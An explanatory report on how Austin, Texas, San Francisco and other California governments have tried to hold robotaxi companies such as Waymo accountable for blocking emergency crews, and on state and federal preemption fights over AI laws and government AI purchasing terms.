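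City staff expect self-driving car companies to draw a geofence of about 1,000 feet around a major emergency, which their cars then avoid. Roger Patterson, a commander in the ambulance service, told council members that the geofence on March 1 was significantly smaller than that, and the city said it was also set up too slowly. Since no law requires the geofence, Austin could only raise these failures with the company. Battalion Chief Matt Holmes described another incident, in October 2025, in which a Waymo car entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and got stuck when the crew filled it with water.

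Patterson and Holmes were speaking on April 29 at a joint meeting of the council's public safety and mobility committees, which Waymo did not attend. Waymo told The Austin Chronicle that it had confidentially briefed officials on lessons learned and planned changes to its emergency procedures. City staff may therefore know what Waymo intends to change, but council members could not question the company in public, and residents cannot check whether it makes those changes. Miriam Schoenfield of the Texas Streets Coalition said the company's absence showed the need for a policy that holds it accountable.

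Higher authorities responded far less to vehicles blocking an ambulance than to vehicles passing school buses. The city's evidence about ambulances was older and arguably concerned a greater danger. But it consisted mostly of officers' accounts and unvalidated reports, and no Texas agency had the power to act on them until the end of May.

### The state permit system

Senate Bill 2807, a 2025 law, created that power. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) and the state police agency, the Department of Public Safety, then wrote the rules, and enforcement began on May 28, 2026. Anyone who runs driverless cars commercially without authorization now commits a misdemeanor for each day of operation.

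The authorization is easy to get. A company states in writing that its cars can obey traffic law and meet the other conditions, most of which date from 2017. One new condition is that a car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop if its system fails. The company must also give the Department of Public Safety a plan explaining how emergency crews can reach its support staff, move or tow a car, and tell whether the car is driving itself. The state charges no fee and does not test the cars. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* does not require companies to report miles, stoppages or incidents to the state, and it keeps the ban on local rules.

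Residents and cities can now send complaints to TxDMV through an online form, according to the department's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). TxDMV can suspend a company that fails to keep its paperwork up to date, but the law lets it act on safety grounds only if serious bodily injury has occurred or is likely. The department says it is unlikely to act on anything less, according to its web page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. In a safety case, the company gets time to correct the problem, then a review, then a hearing. If the state does not hold the hearing within 60 days, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

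Austin's school bus videos would meet this test more easily than its dashboard entries. A car that drives past a stopped bus while a child is in the road is arguably likely to injure someone seriously, and the district could send TxDMV the video. The company would probably still avoid suspension by certifying that it had updated its software, and Waymo told the district on November 5 that it had done so. The blocked ambulance would be a weaker case, because a delayed patient's injuries come from the shooting, and officials had said the delay did little harm. Most of the dashboard's 248 entries would fall well short of the test.

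Local police kept their authority to enforce traffic law. In 2023, city staff were unsure how to ticket a car with no driver, but by July 2026 Waymo had received 83 tickets in Austin, 64 of them for the same parking habit, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). Tickets don't restrict how a company operates, but unlike the dashboard, they create a verified record.

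### How much Austin contributed to the new law

Castignoli told the Mobility Commission in July 2025 that the safety information, the emergency plan and the state's power to suspend permits were "all things we really advocated for." The emergency plan matches what Austin's fire crews complained about in 2023, when they struggled to reach Cruise's staff and get its cars moved. The city's records from that year gave it specific cases to bring to lawmakers, and the emergency plan is the part of the statute that the log most likely influenced.

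The legislative documents don't mention them, however. Senate Bill 2807 began as a bill about trucking companies that use independent contractors, and the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) still gave that as the bill's only purpose after it passed. Lawmakers added the driverless-car provisions by amendment at third reading, the last stage before a chamber's final vote. A separate bill on driverless cars, Senate Bill 2425, also proposed giving TxDMV the power to suspend operations, and its analysis says only that problems "in the governance of AVs still persist." California had required companies to file similar emergency plans since 2018, so Texas lawmakers could have borrowed the idea without hearing from Austin. Companies expanding across Texas also had reasons to want a single state permit.

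The stronger evidence came too late to influence the bill, which the governor signed in June 2025, two months before the first recorded bus violation and nine months before the shooting. Both state agencies finished their rules while the bus videos were in the news, but they could not change the injury threshold, which the statute sets. Austin's advocacy therefore gets modest credit for a result at the third grade, and the city regained no authority.

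In April 2026 city officials were still asking for faster geofences, better access to company data and a clearer way to cite violations. Captain Matt McElearney of the fire department also wanted crews to have more authority to take control of a car in an emergency. The state Senate's transportation committee scheduled a hearing for July on how the new rules were working, including their effect on traffic safety.

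## California's new robotaxi rules and renewed pressure from cities, 2024–2026

On July 1, 2026, California's police and fire departments got faster geofences and a way to cite driverless cars, versions of two things Austin was still asking for. The state also began to demand more data from the companies. California's cities had originally asked the legislature for the power to decide how many robotaxis could operate on their streets, but they did not get it.

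### The local-control bill

Dave Cortese, a Democratic state senator from San José, introduced Senate Bill 915 in January 2024, five months after the CPUC let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. The bill would have let a city limit the number of robotaxis a company ran there, and where and when it could charge for rides, according to Government Technology's *California Approves Waymo's Expansion Beyond San Francisco*. San Francisco passed a resolution supporting the bill that March. The Teamsters applauded the city for putting public safety first, though the union also had drivers' jobs to protect (Teamsters, 2024).

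The bill reached the Assembly Transportation Committee, but Cortese withdrew it that summer because, he said, the committee wanted to strip out "the bill's essential element of local control." The same week, the CPUC upheld Waymo's expansion into Los Angeles and San Mateo County over local officials' protests.

Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, argued that companies might have had to follow different rules in adjacent cities. A ride from San Francisco to San José, for example, crosses several smaller cities, any of which could have banned paid rides at the time of the trip. This is a real problem but probably a manageable one. Waymo already operates under separate terms at three airports, with different fees and pickup points, and its cars can follow a boundary on a map. The powers that Government Technology describes would not have let cities change how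 cars brake or merge, which would be much harder to vary from town to town. A stronger concern is that some cities might have set the limit at zero.

David Canepa, a San Mateo County supervisor, argued that the bill would give cities bargaining power. He said the county had "not heard a peep" from Waymo about its plans and that the bill "forces them to the table to talk with us." San Francisco's experience supports him. The city told the CPUC in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) that companies cooperate most when a permitting decision is pending, so a power that a city seldom used could still have been useful.

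Cities would lose little under uniform state rules if the state closely policed blocked streets. The strongest argument for local control was that the state wasn't doing this when Cortese wrote his bill. In 2023, neither the CPUC nor the DMV even required companies to report a car that stopped in traffic.

Cortese promised to try again. In September 2025 LADOT's *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recommended that Los Angeles support bills that prioritize local control. By April 2026 a resolution supporting another Cortese measure, Senate Bill 1246, was before the Los Angeles City Council (2026). The bill would create state penalties of up to $10,000, payable to the local government, for each vehicle that obstructed emergency operations. It would also require monthly public reports on stoppages and response times.

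### What passed instead

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower bill, Assembly Bill 1777, in September 2024. It was written by Phil Ting, an assemblymember from San Francisco. His office's *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets* described it as a direct response to events in the city, including cars that impeded firefighters and drove into crime scenes. Darius Luttropp, a deputy fire chief who had helped present the department's complaints to the CPUC in 2023, welcomed its "critical first steps." The law gave companies until July 1, 2026, to comply.

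The DMV filled in the details with regulations that the state approved in April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. The best-known change closes the gap that had kept police from citing a car without a driver. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. An officer who sees a driverless car commit an alleged traffic violation may tell the company's remote operator that a notice is coming.
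2. The officer leaves the notice where the car keeps its registration papers, or hands it to a company employee at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, police deliver it to the address in the company's emergency plan.
3. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The limit is 24 hours if the officer asks for priority review because the car's driving put someone at risk.
4. The DMV reviews the incident, investigates if necessary, and decides what the company has to fix, as its spokesman Jonathan Groveman explained to the Miami Herald.

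The memo sets no fine for a notice, but a company can lose its permit for failing to pass one on to the DMV. Because the DMV relies on companies to report their own notices, a police department that wants to be sure the DMV has seen them all should keep copies.

A notice is a trained officer's written allegation that a car broke a specific law, not a court's finding. For a city building a record, it is still better than the mostly unverified reports that San Francisco had to rely on in court.

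It is too early to say whether the notices change anything. The memo does not provide for publishing them or the number issued, and the DMV did not cite any when it publicly explained its November freeway order. A city can count the notices its own officers write, but it has to ask the DMV what action followed.

Parking tickets, which police could always issue, are publicly counted. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 of them between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, or about $115 each, according to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*. The pace rose from 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026, but without the size of the fleet nobody can tell whether the cars parked worse or there were more of them. The fines have not visibly discouraged the company. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reported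 that in November somebody filmed a Waymo car driving through the city with a ticket still stuck to its windshield.

Most other provisions in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also match complaints that cities had logged or raised with the state.

| Cities' complaint | New rule | What it leaves open |
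|---|---|---|
| Crews could not get a stopped car moved | Company answers emergency crews within 30 seconds; crews can drive the car themselves | An answered call does not move a car |
| Cars drove into fire and police scenes | Local officials can order an area cleared, and cars must start leaving within two minutes | A stalled car cannot leave |
| Police could not cite moving violations | Notices of noncompliance | No fine for the violation |
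| Nobody had to report stops in traffic | Companies report immobilized cars, system failures, hard braking and miles driven | Whether cities will see the details |
| No limits on the fleet | DMV can restrict fleet size, location, speed and operation in bad weather | The DMV decides, and cities can only ask |

Under the rule in the second row, a local emergency official in California can now close an area to driverless cars until an emergency is over, and a company that disobeys risks losing its permit. San Francisco used to send companies messages asking them to avoid an area, and Austin still relies on companies to voluntarily draw a boundary around a major emergency. The California rule meets the fourth grade on the yardstick, authority returned, but it covers only emergencies, and the DMV decides the punishment.

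The remaining changes in the table belong at the third grade, action by the authority that holds the power. San Francisco's fire reports contributed a good deal to these changes, because the bill's author was from the city, named its incidents and wrote provisions that fit them. The emergency provisions became binding a little over four years after the first entries in the city's log in May 2022.

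The rules do less to address San Francisco's 2023 objection that the companies had driven too little to show whether their cars were safe. Companies must now complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply for commercial service. At the national rate, human drivers would injure about 0.04 people over 50,000 miles, so the DMV can learn almost nothing about injury risk from a clean record at that distance. It will have to rely mostly on the structured safety case that companies must also submit, an argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

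### The December 2025 blackout

Six months before the emergency provisions took effect, a blackout in San Francisco showed why they were needed. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about 30 percent of the city, and Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections and in traffic lanes.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stoppages rather than cars. According to Waymo figures quoted by SFMTA, 829 of the company's cars were operating in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., and they had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, or about two each. Waymo said that 96 percent of the stoppages ended when the car drove on. That leaves up to 64 in which somebody had to fetch the car, close to SFCTA's figure of at least 63.

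On the day of the blackout, San Francisco recorded 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. That was one incident for every 38 stoppages, which offers a rare chance to see how much a city's log misses. The comparison is rough, because a quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car and a two-minute stall on a quiet street may not bother anyone. But the city also recorded fewer incidents than there were cars that had to be fetched, and people were most likely to notice those stops. Muni controllers said they had heard of more blocked buses and trains than they had time to write down.

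Seven of the 42 reports involved Muni vehicles stuck behind Waymo cars, one of them for 41 minutes. Firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., 911 dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, most of it apparently on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. If Waymo had answered every call within 30 seconds, as companies now must, the wait would have totaled about 15 minutes. 911 received about 40 percent more calls that day than on an average day. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo directly, as he had in June 2025, when five calls to the same line got no effective response.

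The rule on clearing an area might have helped less. The city sent companies messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue. At 5:43 a Waymo car was fully blocking the avenue, and ten minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold about it. A binding order would not have moved a car that was waiting for help from a person. Waymo told supervisors that a surge of requests for remote assistance had slowed its responses, so compliance in the next large emergency depends on how many people the company has on duty.

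At a supervisors' hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo apologized for the disruption and agreed that the city relied too much on emergency crews to move Waymo's cars. The company said it had adjusted its driving system, trained its hotline staff and begun to sort problems by urgency. But its representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic, or when the company would have more capacity. By Waymo's own account, its changes reach the second grade, a change in company conduct. The hearing produced little at the lowest grade, information.

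Waymo attended the San Francisco hearing, but eight weeks later it sent nobody to the Austin council's meeting about the ambulance its car had blocked there. One reason for the difference may be that Waymo wanted access to San Francisco's airport, which had opened to its paying customers only a month before the hearing.

San Francisco also raised the blackout with the CPUC, which had opened a proceeding in August 2025 to write new rules for robotaxi passenger service. In January 2026 the judge in charge asked how the stalled cars had affected emergency crews. SFMTA replied in February that city records were not enough for a full answer, because staff create them to run emergency services rather than to evaluate robotaxis. It asked the commission to work with the DMV on requiring emergency plans that expand as a company's fleet grows, and joint exercises to test those plans.

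Waymo had given the CPUC the detailed stoppage data but claimed it was confidential, so the city could not see where the cars had stalled or for how long. Those details would show, for example, whether stalls cluster around a fire station or a transit line. SFMTA asked the commission to reject such claims early, to avoid repeating the fight over ride-hailing records, which it said had gone on for more than a decade. The request is sensible because a stoppage record, unlike a ride record, can give the time, place and duration without revealing anything about a passenger.

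### July 4 and the cities' new requests

The emergency provisions of Assembly Bill 1777 had been in effect for three days when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the July 4 fireworks. Waymo cars added to the gridlock, and some ran out of battery power and needed towing. In a letter to California's transportation secretary, Lurie wrote that the state's framework "does not adequately address" how driverless cars operate during major incidents, "planned or not," according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He asked for an override that works, more transparency around major events, and proof that the systems can handle large-scale incidents.

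The request for a working override is awkward for the state because the new regulations already require companies to give emergency crews access to one. Lurie cited reports that the override "did not work as designed" that night. If the reports are right, another rule would not fix the problem, and the DMV needs to test the override before an emergency. The case for rules on planned events is stronger, because the DMV describes its geofencing power as a response to a public safety issue, which may or may not include a fireworks crowd that the city has expected for months.

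Waymo said it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transportation technology, thought keeping driverless cars away from major events could work for a while but not permanently, because people still have to get home from late shifts.

Lurie was an unlikely critic because he had welcomed Waymo onto Market Street, which is closed to private cars, and had promoted its airport service. On July 28 he went further and joined Congressman Kevin Mullin, who proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews and driving through crime scenes (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Federal standards would also apply in Austin, where the city can only ask for such protections. But unless Congress says otherwise, a weak federal rule could preempt the stricter California rules that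 San Francisco spent four years getting.

In January 2026, before Waymo began service in San Diego, the board of the region's transit agency urged the state "to restore local control" and let communities vote on whether driverless cars could operate, according to Times of San Diego (2026). The board also planned to protest to the CPUC and the DMV, and sought to keep the cars from serving the airport. A separate regional authority runs that airport, so the transit board, unlike San Francisco's airport, could not impose that condition itself.

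On September 14 the San Diego City Council unanimously urged state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Giraudet's headline, *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles* (2026), overstates the council's action, since the resolution only asks for authority. The resolution is public pressure and has not reached any grade on the yardstick.

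The San Diego campaign also shows what the industry fears about local control. Councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera, who chairs the transit agency's taxi advisory committee, objected in January to companies replacing "people with machines just to boost profits." Voters may well agree, and a legislature could act on that view. But capping robotaxis to protect taxi drivers is different from capping them until they stop blocking fire engines, and Cortese's 2024 bill, as Government Technology described it, would have allowed both. A bill that let cities set limits only in response to documented obstruction would be harder for the industry to oppose.

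### The freeway restriction

The strongest action against Waymo in 2026 came from the DMV and concerned freeways, which cities do not run. On November 5 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which officers weave across the lanes to slow everyone down. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety," according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

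The DMV relied on a pattern that went beyond those two days, pointing to similar incidents on May 18. Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars over driving past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Its federal recall filing described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then resumed freeway service, but the November closure showed that the corrections had not worked. The DMV's stated reason was that the incursions had recurred despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

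Waymo then paused driverless freeway service everywhere, although the DMV's authority covers only California. Outside California, the pause affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that those on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It can resume driverless freeway service in California once it shows the DMV that its cars reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The agency has set no date.

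Little of the evidence behind the DMV's order seems to have come from cities. The DMV's public statements do not identify who reported the construction closures, but the state runs those freeways, and its own patrol cars were on Interstate 280. A driver's video of the Interstate 280 encounter spread widely before the order became public. The most damaging history came from Waymo's own recall filing. The DMV's stated reasons do not include San Francisco's log, the blackout or the July 4 gridlock.

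The cities may still have contributed indirectly. The April 2026 regulations expressly authorize the DMV to impose restrictions much like those San Francisco requested from the CPUC in 2023, and the freeway order resembles the city's proposal, except that the state chose the location. The city's complaints helped build the case for closer regulation of robotaxis, so they probably influenced the DMV's authority to impose restrictions somewhat, even though the evidence came from elsewhere.

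The order came six days after the Route 101 closure and less than six months after the earliest incidents the DMV cited. By contrast, city complaints about blocked fire crews took four years to produce binding rules. After the blackout delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, San Francisco got an apology, a hearing and a round of comments at the CPUC. The order came faster partly because freeways are easy to separate from the rest of Waymo's service. Dealing with blocked streets in the same way would mean shrinking the fleet or closing downtown to its cars, which would hurt the company and its passengers far more.

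The evidence was also more useful because, as with Austin's school buses, a regulator could point to a specific failure that continued after the company said it had fixed it. The regulator didn't need a crash, and Waymo's good crash record, which had helped the CPUC win in court in 2025, did not protect the company. Cities seldom have such evidence about obstruction because they can't see the stoppage data needed to tell whether a fix worked.

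The order does not reduce the number of Waymo cars on city streets, where the company still operates as normal. It may increase Waymo traffic there, because trips that used to take the freeway must now use local roads, if Waymo offers them at all. San Diego's transportation officials renewed their call for local control the day after the order became public, citing the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

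## Limits on state and local AI rules, and AI purchasing terms, 2025–2026

Governments are also disputing who may regulate uses of artificial intelligence other than robotaxis, from chatbots to software that screens job applicants. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any law barring states from regulating AI, so states still had that authority. Cities in Texas and California had already lost some of theirs because both states' AI laws include clauses preempting local rules.

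### What Texas and California took from their cities

Texas's general AI law, House Bill 149, took effect on January 1, 2026. It overrides "any ordinance, resolution, rule, or other regulation" "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems" adopted by a city, county, school district or other political subdivision. The state's own rules are fairly light. They forbid developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime or to discriminate unlawfully, and the attorney general handles almost all enforcement.

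California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on the same day and covers much less. It regulates frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The law preempts local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate these developers "with respect to their management of catastrophic risk."

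California's cities lost few powers they were likely to use, since a city council is poorly placed to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. They can still regulate many ordinary uses of AI. In 2024, San Francisco banned software that helps landlords set rents using competitors' private data, and Senate Bill 53 does not affect that ban. A Texas city that passed the same ban today would probably face a legal challenge if the software counted as AI.

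It is less clear whether the Texas clause limits what a city decides about its own software. A council resolution that forbids staff to put residents' medical records into a chatbot is literally a resolution regarding the use of AI, but the legislature probably didn't mean to forbid it. In the same session it passed Senate Bill 1964, which required the Texas Department of Information Resources to write a code of ethics and minimum standards for local governments that buy or use AI. A cautious city attorney might still put such limits in contracts and staff policies instead of an ordinance. The market participant doctrine would not protect a city from its own state's law.

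### Federal pressure without a federal law

Congress considered preempting state AI laws twice in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that fall through the annual defense bill. House members objected in a letter published by the Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui (2025) that the proposal would keep states and local governments from enforcing their own AI laws. Congress left the proposal out of the defense bill.

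President Donald Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, and asked two federal regulators to consider national standards that might override them.

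An executive order binds federal agencies but cannot preempt a state law by itself. A federal regulator can preempt state law only with authority from Congress, as the FCC found with net neutrality. The order therefore relied mostly on lawsuits, money and the threat of later legislation.

The first test was Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which covers AI used in decisions about jobs, housing and loans. It was the only state AI law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued the state's attorney general on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later. The court agreed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

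The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it "compels discrimination," according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The department did not make a preemption claim, and there was no federal AI statute for Colorado's law to conflict with. xAI also argued that the law was vague and burdened interstate commerce.

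Colorado partly backed down before any court had decided those questions. An order gave companies a reprieve from the law's June 30 start date, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). On May 2 legislators introduced a bill to drop the required bias audits and disclosures and delay the law until January 2027. The lawsuit probably hastened this, but the bill was the state's third attempt to rewrite the law, so legislators had doubts of their own.

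California has resisted more successfully so far. xAI sued in December 2025 to block Assembly Bill 2013, which requires AI developers to post summaries of their training data. A judge refused to suspend the law, and the case is on appeal, according to Jenner & Block.

### The bills in Congress

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation, arguing that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under the framework, states would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their zoning powers over data centers and their control over their own use of AI.

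In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a similar draft, the *Great American AI Act* (2026). It would bar states and their political subdivisions from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what happens before release, such as training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to offer. States could still regulate a model after release, and the ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

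According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which means that similar duties would become federal law and state attorneys general could help enforce them. It would preempt Assembly Bill 2013 and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

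The watermarking example shows how hard it is to separate development from use. Trahan's office counted part of the watermarking law as regulation of development, although a watermark appears on a released product's output, which sounds like use. A rule about use may also require a developer to retrain a model, for instance if a state sets a maximum error rate for software that screens job applicants.

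The sponsors wanted one national standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called the alternative a "fifty-state patchwork." The argument for a national standard is stronger for AI models than for robotaxis. A robotaxi can stay within a mapped area, but a developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state could effectively set the rules for everyone.

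Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum. The draft addresses this only partly by letting state attorneys general sue developers. A federal suit over the same violations would put theirs on hold, and they would be enforcing federal standards without the power to write better ones. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but opposed passing it as written, partly because it wanted narrower preemption.

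On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would bar states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and reports of related incidents. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. California's training-data law would probably survive because it doesn't address catastrophic risk.

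The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. But California could argue in court that its obligations aren't "new," since they took effect months before the bill existed. The summary would count against that reading, though judges usually give more weight to the words of the statute.

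The preemption would also cover more companies than the federal duties would. The act would require safety disclosures only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its preemption clause defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds or owns a model. If a small company trained a biology model with far less computing power, it would have no federal duty to report its tests, even if scientists worried that the model could help design a pathogen, and a state might not be allowed to require those reports. A court could limit the clause to frontier models because the headings of the three areas include "Frontier AI," but the definitions beneath them refer simply to an "AI model."

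Senators were also working on a bill by September, though they had not published its text. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws.

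| | June House draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| States could not regulate | Development of AI models | Developers' disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | Unpublished, but would override state AI laws |
| States would keep | General laws, lawsuits under common law, rules on released models | General laws, rules on AI use, protection of minors | Unpublished |
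| Preemption would expire | After three years | No expiry date | Unpublished |
| Governments' AI purchases | Not mentioned | Protected for "State governments" | Unpublished |

None of this was law in early December 2026. The only preemption in force was in the two state clauses against local rules. California's frontier law still applied to developers, and New York's was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

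### The GovAI Coalition's documents

Governments can also set terms when they buy AI. San José, California, organized the GovAI Coalition in late 2023, and hundreds of public agencies have joined. The coalition publishes free templates so that small towns don't have to write their own AI contracts. The most important templates for companies are a fact sheet that vendors fill in and a model vendor agreement.

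The fact sheet resembles a nutrition label. It covers the system's purpose, its training and test data, its inputs and outputs, how the vendor measures accuracy and bias, when the system works badly, and how the vendor updates it. The model agreement covers disclosure, testing, incident notice, audit and termination. To see what each term can do, suppose a county buys a chatbot that answers residents' questions about food aid.

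If the county attaches the completed fact sheet to the contract, a false answer can become a breach of contract. But the company selling the chatbot may have built it on a model from OpenAI or Google, and may know almost nothing about the training data. Assembly Bill 2013 helps buyers by requiring the original developer to publish a summary of that data. The June House draft was aimed at developers, but it would have removed this source of information and could have left public buyers knowing less.

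The county should try the chatbot on its own cases before paying for it, since a vendor's standard test may not show how well it handles food aid rules. If the chatbot answers 2 percent of questions wrong, the chance that it makes no mistakes on *n* independent test questions is 0.98ⁿ. With 50 questions that is about 36 percent, so a county could easily conclude that the chatbot was perfect. It would need roughly 150 questions to bring the chance down to 5 percent. The county also needs to repeat the test after major updates, as Austin's school district learned when a software release caused Waymo's cars to drive past stopped buses.

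**Incident notice.** A contract can require the vendor to tell the county about problems that companies don't have to report to any regulator. The FRONTIER Act's "critical safety incidents" are events such as the theft of a model or a developer's loss of control over it. A chatbot that wrongly told 400 families they didn't qualify for food aid would not count. The contract therefore has to define an incident in the county's own terms. It should also cover errors that other customers find in the same product, so that each county doesn't have to discover the same fault itself.

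An **audit** clause lets the buyer check the vendor's answers against records such as test results and logs of the chatbot's conversations. It is probably the hardest clause to use, because a small county has no one who can evaluate a language model. Agencies that buy the same product could share the cost of one audit if the contract lets them share the findings. Vendors often treat such records as confidential, and a weak clause would leave the county able to read them but not discuss them publicly, as San Francisco was with the records it subpoenaed from Lyft.

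**Termination.** A county can't fine a vendor as a regulator would, so it relies on the right to end the contract to enforce the other terms. To use that right, it has to be able to replace the product, get its data back and keep answering residents in the meantime. Several companies sell capable chatbots, so a threat to leave is more believable than it was for states buying internet service in places with one provider. The threat is much less believable when the AI is a new feature in software the county has used for years, such as its payroll or police records system.

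### State standards for AI vendors

States have begun to set similar terms for their own purchases. Since 2024, California has required bidders to disclose on a standard form any generative AI, which is software that produces text or images. In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications that would require AI vendors to explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations.

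Texas's Senate Bill 1964 focuses on AI systems that affect important decisions about people. The state agency that uses such a system, or the vendor that supplies it, must assess its risk of unlawful harm, its limitations and its handling of information. This is hardly an unusual burden for vendors, since the same questions appear in the coalition's fact sheet. Texas cities will also have state standards for their own use of AI, though they may not regulate other people's use.

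The federal government also uses purchasing terms. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and free of ideological bias, and guidance in December told them to put those principles into contracts. States and the White House disagree strongly about what AI companies should do, but both treat purchase contracts as a legitimate way to impose their requirements.

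### Have purchasing terms changed AI products?

The fact sheets clearly produce information, the first grade on the yardstick. San José publishes a register of AI systems it has reviewed, which gives residents more information about the city's software than any law required the vendors to disclose. How far the practice has spread is less clear. Membership in the coalition indicates interest, but an agency can join without ever attaching the model agreement to a contract.

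There is little evidence of the second grade, a change in company conduct. The best candidates are government versions of products, such as ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI introduced in January 2025 so that American agencies could run its models in their own cloud accounts. Public buyers' security requirements evidently influenced these versions. But the federal government is the largest customer for them, and a separate government version does not change the product everyone else uses. It is hard to find a case in which a coalition member's contract made a vendor retrain or withdraw a model.

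A single city's purchases are probably too small to influence the largest vendors. A city that bought 5,000 chatbot licenses at $30 a month each would spend $1.8 million a year. That is a large sum for a city, but only about 0.1 percent of the annual revenue of a company that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's highest tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue over three years. Losing the sale would have little effect on such a company, so the largest vendors can offer their standard terms and wait. Smaller companies that sell mainly to local governments have much more reason to agree, so the coalition's terms probably work best on them.

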